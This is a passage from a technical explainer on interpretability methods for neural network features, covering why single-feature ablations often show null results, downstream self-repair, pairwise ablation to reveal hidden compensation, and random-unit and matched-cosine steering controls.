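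Null results from single features are common. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed an image classifier's prediction. Removing several features together can have a much larger effect. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine features together on a word-matching task, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. This shows that the group matters but doesn't identify which features in it are responsible.

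Later parts of the model can also offset a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how removing one attention layer increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in several models, though it was noisy and incomplete.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the signal before it was removed, rather than switching on in response to damage, and that their opposition weakens when the signal does. If a neuron adds 3 to an answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 2, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1.

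They tested this on judgments of whether statements were true. They varied the main signal's strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (reversed), and fitted a straight line to each later unit's contribution:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative slope γ means the unit opposes the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the units because their output weights promote or suppress words for "true" or "false", yet some worked against the model's correct verdict. Someone reading the promoted tokens would have identified the topic of these units correctly but misjudged their role.

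Removing two units together can reveal whether one was hiding the other's effect. If it was, the joint effect will be larger than the sum of the separate effects, as with the later neuron above. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite for 20 pairs of related features in a biology model, where the joint effect was typically about 74% of the sum. The paper calls this redundancy, but it differs from the hiding kind because the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect.

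### Comparing a unit, its neighbor and a random unit

To find out whether A has the same effect as its labeled neighbor B, a researcher can compare both with a random unit R on the same inputs. R's decoder vector should have low cosine similarity with A's, and R should be about as active as B on the test tokens. The size of R's contribution, its activation times its decoder length, should also be similar to B's. Matching length alone would repeat the weakness in Liu and Deng's comparison. Several random units are better than one, because a single one might happen to resemble A.

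The researcher removes A, B and R separately on tokens where all three fire, and records the changes in all the token scores as Δ_A, Δ_B and Δ_R. Li's measure of error, which sums over all the test inputs, suits this comparison:

error = Σ‖Δ_B − Δ_A‖² / Σ‖Δ_A‖²

The error is 0 if the effects are identical, 1 if removing B does nothing, and about 2 if B has an unrelated effect of the same size. Li required an error of 0.25 or less. The researcher then computes the error for the random unit R in the same way. If B's error is 0.9 and R's is 1.9, B's effect is closer to A's than R's is, but it matches A's only slightly better than no effect would.

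Researchers can check for hidden effects by removing pairs of units. The numbers in this invented example show how much the score drops for a token that B should promote according to its label.

| Units removed | Similar effects | Different effects | Hidden effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| A and R | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

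Without the last two rows, the third column would suggest that neither A nor B affects this token. The jump to 1.5 when both are removed indicates that each compensates for the loss of the other. If removing both also changes nothing, A might still have an effect that a third unit compensates for, or it might affect tokens or prompts outside the test.

Many neighbors rarely fire on the same token, which makes this comparison impossible. The researcher can steer instead, adding each unit's direction at the same length to the same prompts. B will then resemble A partly because their directions overlap, and a random unit with a low cosine can't control for that. A better control is an artificial direction with the same cosine c to A as B has:

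d = c·d_A + √(1 − c²)·w

Here d_A is A's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and w is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to it. If B's effect is no closer to A's than the effects of many such directions, the overlap explains the resemblance. If it is clearly closer, the parts of A and B that point in different directions also have some effects in common. Steering can't show that A has this effect in ordinary use, so the researcher still needs to remove A on inputs where it fires without steering.
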